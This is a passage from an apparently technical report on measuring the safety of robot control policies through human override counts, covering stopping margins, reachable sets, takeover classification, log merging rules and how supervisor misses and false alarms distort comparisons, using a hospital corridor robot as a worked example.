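A robot that sits idle in its charging bay breaks few rules and needs no overrides. Peng and colleagues found that policies they had not trained on the tasks were safe in about 78–83% of episodes but succeeded in less than 2%. In half to four-fifths of the safe episodes, the robot never touched an object that mattered to the task.

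They therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

violation rate = share of episodes in which the robot touches a task object × violation rate in those episodes

Before training, π0.5 touched an object in 41% of episodes and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all episodes. After training, it touched an object in 84% of episodes and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% of all episodes. The overall rate fell by only a fifth, although the policy broke rules much less often when it touched an object. For π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%, while the rate among episodes with contact fell. The share of episodes with contact corresponds to how often a policy reaches states where it could do harm, and the rate of rule-breaking in those episodes corresponds to how it behaves there.

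Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, use a finer unit than the episode. They count each occasion on which a safety rule comes into play, such as the moment the gripper closes on an object, after which the grasp must stay stable until release. The score is

violations per opportunity = number of violations ÷ number of times a rule came into play

If a robot makes 200 grasps and 10 become unstable, its score for that rule is 0.05, whether the grasps took place in 20 episodes or 200. A policy that gets further through its tasks, and so faces more risky situations, does not get a worse score for that alone.

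Huang and colleagues applied this to seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 kitchen tasks. On LIBERO, the more successful policies committed far fewer violations per opportunity (correlation −0.99). On the kitchen tasks, the more successful policies tended to commit more violations per opportunity (correlation +0.66), but that comparison included only five policies, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. The kitchen result is better evidence that the LIBERO pattern does not hold everywhere than that capable policies are more dangerous.

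The LIBERO result also fits poorly with the one in *SafeVLA-Bench*, where success was a much weaker indicator of safety on the same collection of tasks. OpenVLA shows how the choice of measure can matter. Huang and colleagues found that it had the worst collision score of their seven policies, while Fan and colleagues, who counted safe episodes, ranked it above GR00T-N1.7. The two teams used different rules, denominators and sets of policies, any of which could explain the contrast.

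Some successful episodes were still unsafe when violations were measured per opportunity. For most kinds of kitchen task, violations per opportunity were lower in successful episodes than in all episodes. For plating and serving food they were higher, at about 0.10 compared with 0.06, so the robot seems to have reached its goal partly through unsafe contact. Violations per opportunity also rose with task length, from about 0.03 for the simplest tasks to 0.075 for the longest.

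### From simulated violations to real robots

A simulator has to model friction, contact and falling objects accurately before we can learn much from its violation counts about a real robot. Peng and colleagues compared simulation with a physical robot arm by running twelve matched combinations of policy, task and conditions 30 times each in both settings. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for the success rate and 0.88 for the rate of safe successes. For the violation rate it was 0.09, which is practically no relation.

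The test was rough because the real scenes only approximated the simulated ones and the operator judged the real violations by eye. Still, it suggests that developers can use a simulator to predict which policy will finish its task more often, but not how often that policy will do something unsafe. In a small trial on a real arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful rollouts were unsafe. They also note that their simulator smooths out very short impacts, so its contact forces are partly a product of the software.

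### Training that changes safety and performance differently

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that made a robot safer but slightly reduced its performance, which suggests that accuracy and safety do not depend entirely on the same abilities. During the demonstrations, a program alters the expert's commands to push the robot towards the nearest danger. It calculates the push from a map of the states from which the robot could no longer avoid a crash. The expert has to correct for the push, so the recordings contain many more recoveries from risky positions.

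The first test used a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal between obstacles. As the maximum disturbance rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.6 of the largest possible turning command, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 19% to 11% and then 7%. Over the same range, the average cost of a collision-free run, which combines distance from the goal, contact with obstacles and control effort, rose by about 6%. Part of that rise may be because a safer policy finishes more runs from difficult starts without a collision, and those runs then count toward its average. Random disturbances of the same general kind did not make the policy safer, so the improvement came from practice in the dangerous states rather than from variety in general.

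In a simulated aircraft that had to taxi down a runway, a stronger disturbance cut the share of runs that left the runway from 66% to 11%. It also increased the aircraft's mean squared distance from the centreline from 9.5 to 14.1. A score based on closeness to the centreline would therefore have favoured the policy that ran off the runway six times as often. Ciftci and colleagues also flew a small quadrotor between obstacles, five times in each of four layouts. The policy trained by ordinary behavioural cloning crashed in 11 of the 20 flights, while their policy never crashed.

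Fan and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different method. They collected pairs of successful rollouts from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. On average, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success scores could not have guided this training, because both rollouts in every pair succeeded.

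### Disagreement at the critical moments

Most of these experiments replace accuracy with a different kind of measurement. Another option is to keep comparing the policy with the expert, but only in states where a mistake could be serious. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, did this while testing AIM, a training method in which a simulated car learns when to ask an expert for help. They called a state safety-critical if the expert's command there was large:

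√(steering² + acceleration²) > 0.5

Both commands range from −1 to 1, so a sharp turn or hard braking exceeds the threshold. The researchers then measured the share of these states where the learner's action differed from the expert's by more than a set amount.

During training, this share fell faster with AIM than with two methods that ask for help when the network is uncertain. After training, the AIM policy completed 82% of test drives without help, compared with 60% and 58% for the other two and 84% for the expert. The score is close to what the hospital would need to notice that Policy A errs on 6% of critical steps. However, the threshold is a crude measure of danger, because strong acceleration on an empty road would exceed it and a small steering correction beside a cliff would not.

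Cai and colleagues also give an example relevant to the uncertainty weights of Aich and colleagues. When a car ahead suddenly turned right, the expert judged that it had to intervene, but the learner's uncertainty stayed below the threshold for requesting help. The example shows that a policy can be confident just when it needs an override. It does not refute the weighting, because the two teams estimate uncertainty in different ways.

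### How much evidence involves human overrides

Almost all the safety figures above count failures or broken rules, which are not the same as overrides. A robot that nudges a bottle by 6 mm breaks a rule in *SafeVLA-Bench*, but a supervisor would probably not intervene. A well-timed override also prevents the failure that would otherwise have been counted. The simulated robots had no supervisor to stop them before an accident. Their results support the claim that success and safety can diverge, but they do not measure how often a person would have stepped in.

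Cai and colleagues record both interventions and disagreement, but their expert is a trained neural network, and no people took part. At the start of training, the expert decides when to intervene, and it does so whenever its action differs from the learner's by more than a set amount. An intervention during this phase is just a large disagreement, so comparing the two measures can't identify a policy that differs from the expert without needing help.

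More direct evidence comes from a real car with a human safety driver. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) trained networks to steer along narrow Estonian rally roads. Some networks used camera images and others used images from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The safety driver took over when they perceived too much danger to the car or the people in it. The researchers excluded interventions at junctions and those caused by other traffic, because they had not trained the networks for either. The number of remaining interventions is close to a count of safety overrides. They also computed each network's average steering error on recordings of human driving.

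Two of their camera networks, trained in the same way, each drove about 8.4 km on a road that was not in their training data. The first needed 2 interventions, one every 4,232 metres, and the second needed 4, one every 2,091 metres. Yet the first was over a metre from the path a human had driven for 0.96% of the time, compared with 0.69% for the second. With so few interventions, the difference between the networks could be chance, but the figures illustrate that straying from the human's path and needing an override are separate events.

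Tampuu and colleagues then asked which scores from recorded data correlated with driving quality on the road. The smoothness of a network's steering predictions correlated as strongly as its average error. They had tried smoothness because jerky steering often seemed to come just before an intervention. Smoothness is calculated without the expert's actions, so in this trial measuring agreement with the expert had no advantage over measuring smoothness.

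Both scores were meaningful only for the conditions in which the recordings were made. On snow, the LiDAR networks' distance between interventions fell from about 4,000 metres to between 226 and 425 metres. The researchers had expected such a change. They assumed that summer data would give no information about winter driving, so they calculated the error only on recordings from the same season as the road test.

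This direct evidence is limited because the trial covered one 4.3 km stretch of road in both directions, used at most three copies of each main type of network, and had to test the camera and LiDAR networks in different weather. It shows that a team can collect human overrides and average error for the same policies, and that average error is not the only informative measure of driving. The trial is too small to establish how often the two scores rank policies in opposite orders. The case for such reversals still rests mainly on the calculation for A and B and on the simulated results for success and safety.

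## Defining the vulnerable state and what counts as an override

Tampuu and colleagues had to decide which takeovers to leave out of their count. The hospital has to make similar choices for its corridor robot, and it should write them down before the first delivery. Otherwise, once the staff know which policy was running at each takeover, anyone who prefers Policy A can find reasons to drop a few borderline cases from its 12 takeovers. The hospital has to define where a vulnerable state begins, which takeovers count, and how to calculate a number from the log.

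### A margin in metres

The simplest way to define a vulnerable state is by a physical margin. While the supervisor reacts, the robot carries on at its current speed, v. It then brakes at a steady rate, a, until it stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same model of stopping to keep robots clear of people. With t for the reaction time,

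required distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

If a robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, its supervisor takes 1 second to react, and its brakes slow it at 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 m to stop. It is in a vulnerable state if it is heading for the stairs from less than 2.25 m away and the supervisor has not begun to react. The robot covers two-thirds of this distance during the reaction time, so the margin depends heavily on who is supervising. With a supervisor who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the robot needs 3 m. With the original supervisor and half the speed, it needs only 0.94 m.

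The log records when the supervisor took control, which is after the one-second reaction time has passed. From then on, the robot needs only its braking distance of 0.75 m, so a takeover logged 1.2 m from the stairs came in time, with 0.45 m to spare. Comparing the 1.2 m with the full 2.25 m, which includes the distance travelled during the reaction, would count the reaction time twice.

To use this definition, the hospital needs a map of the hazards, the robot's speed and position, and stopping tests on the real floor with a full load. The definition is harder to apply when the hazard moves. For people, industrial standards add the distance a person could cover before the robot stops. If no sensor tracks the person's speed, ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, gives default speeds of 1.6 m/s at separations above half a metre and 2.0 m/s below that, according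 to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. The corridor robot takes two seconds to stop, including the supervisor's reaction. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, which increases the margin to 5.45 m. In a busy corridor, almost every encounter would then count as a vulnerable state, although most people step aside. The hospital could reasonably assume a lower walking speed, but it has to choose that speed in advance.

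The margin is much shorter when the reaction is automatic. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for an arm that moves at up to 0.3 m/s and whose controller reacts in 0.08 seconds. The full formula adds the person's movement, the robot's movement before it starts to brake, its stopping distance, an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it, and two allowances for measurement error. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, the total is about 35 cm, about half of it from the person's movement. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), these formulas are now in a binding annex of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots.

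For some robots, the stopping distance depends on the policy. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking robot's stopping time varies with its balancing policy and with where it is in its stride, so the researchers could only use the longest time they measured. Two policies for the same robot may therefore need different margins. Distance is not a useful measure for other hazards, such as a glass slipping out of a gripper.

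### States from which no control avoids failure

A developer can also work out whether any available commands would still prevent the failure, instead of measuring a distance. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) calls a state an "inevitable collision state" if every path the aircraft could fly from it ends in a collision. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) adds a time limit. Its "backward reachable tube", a type of reachable set, contains every state from which the robot cannot avoid failure within a given period.

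The calculation starts from a safety function l(s), which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failures. The value V(s) is the lowest l that the robot will meet from state s onwards if it always takes the best action:

V(s) = the smaller of l(s) and the highest V(next state) that any action can reach

A program can use this rule to work backwards from the failures. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that a negative V means the system will fail whatever it does.

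For a corridor robot that can brake but not steer, V is the distance left before the top step, l, minus the braking distance, v² ÷ (2 × a), where v is the robot's speed and a is its deceleration while braking. At 1.5 m/s with a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², V is +0.25 m when the robot is one metre from the stairs and can still stop, and −0.25 m when it is half a metre away and can't.

This definition puts the start of the danger at 0.75 m from the stairs, whereas the physical margin puts it at 2.25 m. They differ because the reachable-set calculation assumes perfect control from this instant, but the supervisor needs a second to react. To allow for that delay, the developer can predict the robot's state one second ahead under the policy and check whether it is in the reachable set. The two definitions then agree when the robot drives straight at the stairs. The reachable set also accounts for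 swerving, whereas the margin is too cautious for a robot that could swerve.

This approach needs a model of how the robot moves, limits on its commands, a list of failures and an assumption about how everything else will move. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) searches recorded traffic for moments when a collision had become unavoidable. For each moment, a program looks for an evasive path within the limits of the tyres' grip, assuming that the other vehicles would have followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. This assumption is plausible for a second or two. Over longer periods, other drivers would also brake or swerve, so some collisions that the program classifies as unavoidable would not have happened.

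The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. The car model in that work has four variables (two for position, one for speed and one for heading). With 100 values for each, a grid has 100 million cells, and each additional variable multiplies that by 100. A seven-jointed arm, with a position and a speed for each joint, would need 10²⁸ cells. A neural network can replace the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports one that takes more than 16,000 sensor inputs and kept a small physical racing car from colliding. But the network's values are approximate, and its errors may occur where they matter most. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) shows that a network trained only on a safety controller's actions gives inaccurate values for the ordinary policy's actions, which are the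 ones the supervisor has to judge.

### A learned estimate of failure

A developer can also train a network to recognise approaching failure from examples. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a monitor of this kind for a robot arm that picks up sweets. At each step, the monitor computes a score from whether the camera can see the object, whether the view resembles the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A network then estimates Q, the lowest score that the robot will meet in the rest of the attempt:

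Q(now) = the smaller of the score now and γ × Q(next step)

Here the factor γ discounts later steps. If Q is zero or above, the monitor predicts that the policy will succeed. If Q is negative, it predicts failure.

The network needs many examples of failure for training, and causing failures on a real arm would be slow and risky. Ahmed and Begum therefore built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workspace, from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy in it roughly 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm and turning them by up to 30 degrees, and about 40% of the runs failed. In tests, the monitor classified 0.84% of unsafe states as safe and 1.58% of safe states as unsafe. They also tried measuring how much the outputs of five copies of the policy differed, but this was little better than guessing because the copies tended to make the same mistake.

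These are good results for a monitor, but Q predicts task failure and does not measure vulnerability. Picking up the wrong sweet, for example, fails the task without hurting anyone. A negative Q also applies to the action the policy has proposed, and another action may still work. When the monitor replaced such actions on the real arm, the success rate rose from 20–25% to 100%. So a negative Q marks a moment when an override would help, whereas in a vulnerable state it may already be too late for one.

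The warning came 410 milliseconds ahead on average, less than half the time our supervisor needs to react. At the arm's 20 steps a second, a false-alarm rate of 1.58% would also mean about 1,100 wrongly flagged steps in an hour of safe operation, though many would probably come in clusters. The estimates become unreliable beyond the 5 cm and 30 degrees used in training, and even within that range the twin predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

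The hospital can use the physical margin for stairs, since they don't move. A reachable set is worth the extra work for a robot that can steer out of danger. A learned estimate is worth it for failures with no obvious geometry, provided that its training examples show harm and not just unfinished tasks.

### Which takeovers are safety overrides

With the margin fixed, the hospital can sort its takeovers into five classes.

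| Class | Example | Safety override? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The robot is about to come within 2.25 m of the stairs, still heading for them | Yes |
| Task help | The supervisor picks up a parcel that the robot has dropped | No |
| Stuck or timed out | The robot has waited behind a parked bed for longer than the limit | No |
| Precautionary | The supervisor feels uneasy, but the robot is slowing normally and is well outside the margin | No |
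| System-initiated | The robot detects a camera fault and asks the supervisor to take over | Only if it was also about to enter a vulnerable state |

"About to" also needs a number. The hospital might count a takeover as a safety override if the robot, on its current course, would have crossed the margin within two seconds. A takeover after a collision belongs in a separate list of incidents because it came too late to prevent the harm.

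A real scheme shows why the classes matter. Aida, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex 2.0*, compared their warehouse robot policy with three others and recorded a human intervention under any of three conditions:

- The robot collided with its surroundings, with itself or with its other arm.
- It kept repeating a movement without making progress.
- It had changed the scene so much that it could no longer recover, for instance by tangling or displacing objects.

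The operator then did the minimum needed to resume from the last recoverable state. The scheme is easy to apply, but none of its conditions describes a safety override. The first describes an incident, the second a stuck robot, and the third mostly help with the task.

In their screw-sorting test, π0.5 placed 40% of screws correctly and needed 24 interventions in ten rollouts, while Diffusion Policy placed 20% correctly and needed 16. Success rate and intervention count therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, as with A and B. Operators mostly stepped in because a screw had rolled out of reach, the robot kept trying for a screw it could not grasp, or a screw had landed in the wrong compartment, so the lower count is not evidence that Diffusion Policy was safer. In the other three tasks, the policies with higher success also needed fewer interventions.

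Task help is easiest to track separately if it has its own column in the log. *UNMAKE* (2026) tests a two-armed robot that takes devices apart. The paper counts each time the operator collects a screw or pulls out a part, and gives the robot no credit for parts it removed with help.

The stuck class needs a time limit. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant waited 10–20 seconds before helping a robot that was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Another participant later thought they could have stepped in sooner. Without a written limit, the size of this class depends on how long each supervisor is willing to wait.

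Precautionary takeovers can be numerous. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) analyses reports from self-driving car tests and describes operators who took over because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust the car. For disengagements that test drivers initiated, it attributes 1,534 causes to the driver and 5,493 to the automated system. Excluding precautionary takeovers makes the count a closer measure of danger, but it also lets the team leave out an inconvenient safety override by labelling it precautionary, so the hospital should publish the number excluded.

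System-initiated takeovers are often grouped with other takeovers. The definition in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) covers both malfunctions that the system detects and takeovers for safety. A policy that stops and asks for help well before a staircase has behaved safely, and counting the request against it would favour a policy that drives on without asking. However, a policy that asks for help at every corner would have few safety overrides but be nearly useless, which is a reason to report these requests too.

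Takeovers made for training should stay out of the log. Under the procedure in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), operators control the robot throughout the first three to five episodes and again after five failures in a row, so a count of those takeovers would mostly reflect the schedule.

The supervisor also needs a rule simple enough to apply in a second. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one operator took over only when a robot hand was about to leave its workspace or drop an object, and handed back control once that danger had passed. Reviewers can classify the interventions in more detail later, from video. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) used recordings of remotely driven cars with a safety driver on board to sort 183 interventions by cause, such as braking too late for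 a sign or drifting out of the lane. They left out interventions due to technical faults or other people's misbehaviour.

### From a log to a count

The robot's computer records many frames a second, and each takeover covers a run of them. The hospital can count overrides in five steps:

1. Mark each frame 1 if the human is in control and 0 if the policy is.
2. Count a takeover wherever a 1 follows a 0, and one more if the log begins with a 1.
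3. If the time between two takeovers is shorter than a set merging gap, treat them as one event.
4. Give each event a class. If a merged event contains takeovers of different classes and one of them was for safety, it is a safety override.
5. Count the safety overrides and divide by the exposure.

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, give formulas for the first two steps. They trained robots through four rounds of human correction and wanted to know how much help each round required. Let h(t) be the mark on frame t, in an episode whose T frames run from 0 to T − 1:

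takeover count = h(0) + sum from t = 1 to T − 1 of (1 − h(t − 1)) × h(t)

intervention fraction = (sum from t = 0 to T − 1 of h(t)) ÷ M

The product in the first formula is 1 only if the human controls frame t and did not control the previous frame. M is the number of frames in the parts of the episode that the researchers annotated, and they count human control only within those parts. If the annotations cover all of a ten-frame episode with the marks 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, the count is 2 and the fraction is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%.

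Before applying the formulas, Ai and colleagues drop any takeover shorter than 15 frames (half a second at 30 frames a second). This removes accidental touches, but a safety count should keep these short takeovers until someone has checked the video, since half a second of braking may have kept the robot off the stairs. Their equipment also leaves the human in control for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds after the operator lets go. This delay merges what would otherwise be two takeovers into one when the operator briefly loosens their grip.

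The choice of gap can change the result considerably. Suppose a ten-minute log from the hospital contains five takeovers, all for safety:

| Takeover | Start (seconds) | End (seconds) | Time since the previous one ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 66 | – |
| 2 | 67 | 70 | 1 second |
| 3 | 74 | 75 | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 310 | 316 | 235 seconds |
| 5 | 324 | 326 | 8 seconds |

| Merging gap | Overrides | Overrides per hour |
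|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 |
| 2 seconds | 4 | 24 |
| 5 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |

The same ten minutes give a rate of 30 or 12 overrides per hour, depending on whether overrides close together are merged. Without merging, a nervous supervisor who lets go and grabs the controls again inflates the count. But if the gap for merging is long, a policy that turns back towards the stairs every time it regains control may get only one override for all those attempts. If Policy A's 12 overrides came in close pairs and Policy B's 4 did not, a long gap would reduce A's count from three times B's to one and a half times. A sensible gap is about as long as the robot needs to settle into normal driving after a handover. The hospital should set the gap beforehand, use it for both policies, and also publish the unmerged count.

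Merging takeovers should affect only the count. The human was in control for 16 seconds of this log, or 2.7% of the time, and counting the gaps between merged takeovers as human control would raise that to as much as 4.8%.

### Count, rate or share of time

A raw count is enough to compare A and B only because both ran for ten hours in the same corridors. Otherwise the count needs a denominator, such as distance or time. Hans and Adamy's 183 interventions occurred over 14,292 km and 648 hours, which is 1.28 per 100 km or 0.28 per hour. Their least experienced drivers averaged about 18 km/h and their most experienced about 23 km/h, so equal rates per kilometre would have given the most experienced drivers nearly 30% more interventions per hour. Kilometres suit hazards in fixed places, such as stairs, while hours suit hazards that come to the robot, such as people walking past. The inverse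 of the hourly rate, the mean time between interventions, is easier to compare with an accuracy score.

A rate per hazardous opportunity applies the *SAFEMANIP* score to safety overrides, dividing them by the number of times the robot faced the hazard. In the worked example, it equals the error rate on critical steps, 6% for A and 2% for B. To calculate it, the hospital must define an opportunity by place or event, for example "the robot comes within 5 m of a staircase", and count the uneventful ones too. Ai and colleagues similarly divide their eight tasks into 29 subtasks and record which ones the robot completes without a takeover. But a policy that avoids the danger by choosing a route away from the stairs gets no credit under this rate, so the hourly rate is still needed.

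Yin and colleagues prefer to measure the share of time under human control, because a brief tap on the pedal and a long recovery should not count equally. On a drawer-opening task, their method reduced this share at the end of training from 11.3% to 1.8%. The share of time measures the operator's workload well, but as a safety measure it can weight overrides wrongly. One second of braking at the top of the stairs matters more than 40 seconds of steering round a parked bed, yet the steering gets 40 times the weight. Even among safety overrides, the length of a takeover depends mostly on how long the recovery takes and hardly at all on how close the robot came to harm.

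In the work of Ai and colleagues, the number of takeovers and the time spent under human control fell together. Between the first and fourth rounds, takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the share of frames under human control by 69.5% and total takeover time by 72.0%. Takeover time fell more than the number of takeovers, so the average takeover also became shorter.

The autonomy percentage that Bojarski and colleagues introduced at NVIDIA in 2016 counts each intervention as six seconds, however long it really lasts. This allowance covers retaking control, re-centring the car and restarting the self-steering. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore give 90%, but the car would have steered itself for 96.7% of the time if each had lasted two seconds, and for 66.7% if each had lasted 20. *AutoDRIVE* (2022) used the same formula for a simulated car, which scored 100% because it needed no interventions,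 but describes the six seconds as the time an unaware person takes to intervene. Because the allowance is fixed, the percentage contains no information beyond the number of interventions per hour, which is easier to interpret.

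## Running the trial and allowing for the human supervisor

The hospital has to run 100 six-minute deliveries under each policy, with a supervisor walking behind the robot. If anything other than the policy differs between the two sets of deliveries, the override counts may differ for that reason instead. A careful protocol removes most such differences, but the supervisor will still make mistakes, and the hospital has to estimate how many.

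### Matching and ordering the deliveries

The deliveries should come in pairs, one under each policy, with the same route, load and starting point. Laboratories that test robot arms match their starting conditions by eye. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the tester resets the objects before each policy's turn to match an overlaid image of the desired scene. *Mulligan* (2026) uses 50 starting arrangements that were not in the training data, spread evenly over the possible positions. The hospital can put a parked bed back in the same place but can't reproduce the foot traffic, so it needs many pairs and should run the two deliveries in each pair close together in time.

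A coin toss should decide which policy goes first in each pair. If Policy A ran for one week and Policy B for the next, any change in the building would look like a difference between the policies. *Mulligan* cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in 0 of 8 from identical starting conditions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. Chance alone would produce such a drop only about once in 500 tries. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) lists lighting, wear and the operator's attention as things that drift during a test, and mixes the policies' runs together so that the drift affects them about equally.

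The supervisor should not know which policy is running. In *RoboArena* (2025), a central server picks two policies and doesn't tell the evaluator which they are. The operators in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) see only an anonymous label. *Mulligan* also reshuffles the labels for every starting arrangement and keeps the key sealed until the session ends. With fixed labels, a supervisor who had seen "policy 1" head for the stairs would watch it more closely from then on. It also helps if the supervisor has no stake in the result. The evaluator in the example report from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) had not helped collect the data or train the policies.

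Hiding the label may not be enough, because an attentive supervisor will soon recognise B if it slows down at every door. To check for this, the supervisor can write down after each delivery which policy they think was running. If these guesses are right much more than half the time, the supervisor's expectations may have affected the override count.

### Supervisors, instructions and shifts

The same people should supervise both policies, because people differ greatly in how much they intervene. Ai and colleagues had three operators with different amounts of experience train a robot arm to hang up a mug, in three rounds of 25 episodes. In the first round, the operators controlled the arm for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. Over all three rounds, the shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%, so the operators became more alike but still differed. These are shares of time rather than counts of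 safety overrides, and three people are too few to show how much operators vary in general. Still, if the second operator had supervised only policy A and the first only policy B, A could have looked twice as bad solely because of who supervised it.

A person's own style can also vary. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) asked people supervising a simulated car to try two styles: a few long takeovers, or many short ones. They wanted to know which trained the car better (the short ones did), but in a safety trial the choice of style would change the count. The hospital therefore needs a written rule. It could put tape on the floor 2.25 m from the top step and give the supervisor these instructions:

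- Take over if the robot reaches the tape at full speed and is still heading for the stairs.
- Take over if it is heading for a person and you don't expect it to stop in time.
- Do not take over because it is slow or because you would have driven differently.
- If it is stuck, wait for the time limit before helping.

Supervisors then need practice with the controls and some idea of how the robot usually behaves. In *MILE* (2025), Korkmaz and Bıyık studied when people intervene. They gave each participant a training period and then showed them three runs of the robot's initial policy. The hospital should show supervisors equal numbers of unlabelled runs from A and B, so that neither is more familiar. Practice should continue until the supervisor's reaction time settles, because the 2.25 m margin is based on a one-second reaction time. The hospital should exclude all of these runs from the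 count.

Li and colleagues kept sessions to about an hour, with at least three hours of rest afterwards. On that schedule, one session has room for ten deliveries, or five pairs, if resetting takes no time. The 100 pairs would take 20 sessions, which two supervisors working two sessions a day could finish in five days. Both deliveries of a pair should fall in the same session, so that the supervisor's fatigue affects both policies.

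Short shifts do not prevent boredom. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) points out that people's ability to supervise does not change in proportion to how often the automation fails, which makes supervision harder as the system improves. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) hypothesizes that people will trust a competent robot so much that they expect it to recover until it is too late to correct it. Although this is not a result, it is a reason to mix the policies within each session. If A needs an override every 50 minutes and B every two and a half hours, a supervisor who watched only B would sit through much longer quiet stretches. With the deliveries mixed, the supervisor has to step in every 75 minutes on average and can't relax for one policy in particular.

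The last rule covers when to hand back control. If the supervisor lets go while the robot still points at the stairs, the same mistake may cause a second override. If they hold on until the robot is past the stairs, they have driven the dangerous part of the route themselves, and the policy has faced one fewer hazard. A reasonable rule is to return control once the robot is outside the margin, aligned with the corridor and steady for two seconds. The equipment can help. On the robots Ai and colleagues used, touching the controls gives the operator control of the whole robot at once, so the policy can't drive the base while a person moves the arms. After release, the policy plans again from the robot's new position.

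### Misses and false alarms

Even under this protocol, the supervisor is an imperfect detector. Call it an approach when the robot would enter a vulnerable state if nobody took over. The supervisor will miss some approaches and will sometimes take over when there was none. The expected count is then

expected overrides = true approaches × detection rate + false alarms

Suppose the 12 and 4 overrides from the earlier example are the numbers of true approaches, and the supervisor detects 90% of them. Policy A drives smoothly and causes one false alarm in ten hours. Policy B causes ten in the same time because it hesitates at doors and makes small steering corrections, both of which look alarming.

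| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True approaches | 12 | 4 |
| Detected | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Missed | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| False alarms | 1 | 10 |
| Expected overrides | 11.8 | 13.6 |

B approaches danger a third as often as A but has a higher expected override count. If A's count stays fixed, B's exceeds it once B causes more than 8.2 false alarms, or about one every 73 minutes.

Misses are less likely than false alarms to reverse the ranking. Without false alarms, A would have the lower count only if the supervisor detected its approaches at less than a third of the rate for B's. But misses can distort the size of the difference. If long quiet stretches reduced detection to 60% for B alone, the counts would be 10.8 for A and 2.4 for B, and A would seem 4.5 times as dangerous as B instead of three times. A missed approach may also end in harm, so a poor supervisor can produce a low override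 count and many incidents, and trials should report both counts together.

The hospital can undo the distortion if it knows the supervisor's error rates:

true approaches = (observed overrides − false alarms) ÷ detection rate

For B this gives (13.6 − 10) ÷ 0.9 = 4. Sorting takeovers by class already removes false alarms made well outside the margin. It is harder to identify cases in which the robot was heading for the stairs but would have braked by itself, because the hospital has to work out what would have happened without the takeover.

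The hospital has to stage failures to measure the detection rate. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which the automation silently steered the car towards a collision with a motorcycle during every automated drive. Drivers had been told only to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely. A second motorcycle posed no threat, and the dangerous one's position varied so that drivers could not learn where to look. The hospital could similarly mark a "staircase" on a level floor, away from the real stairs, and occasionally send the robot across the line.

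If the supervisor stopped 18 of 20 staged failures, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. A's 10.8 detected approaches would then correspond to about 11 to 16 true ones. The estimated detection rate is probably too high, because frequent staged failures keep people more alert than an ordinary shift does. Neither policy's count should include overrides of staged failures.

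### Why people take over

B's ten false alarms are hypothetical, but drivers describe similar takeovers. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving Beta. Many took over before the car had done anything wrong, because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust it with the next manoeuvre. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows whether the car would have crashed. One driver recalled a passenger saying after a takeover, "it would have turned, but it looks scary." Another thought the car would probably have got through the corners safely but took over because it did not drive the way they would. A third turned the system off near a woman with a dog because they expected an embarrassing turn, not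 a collision.

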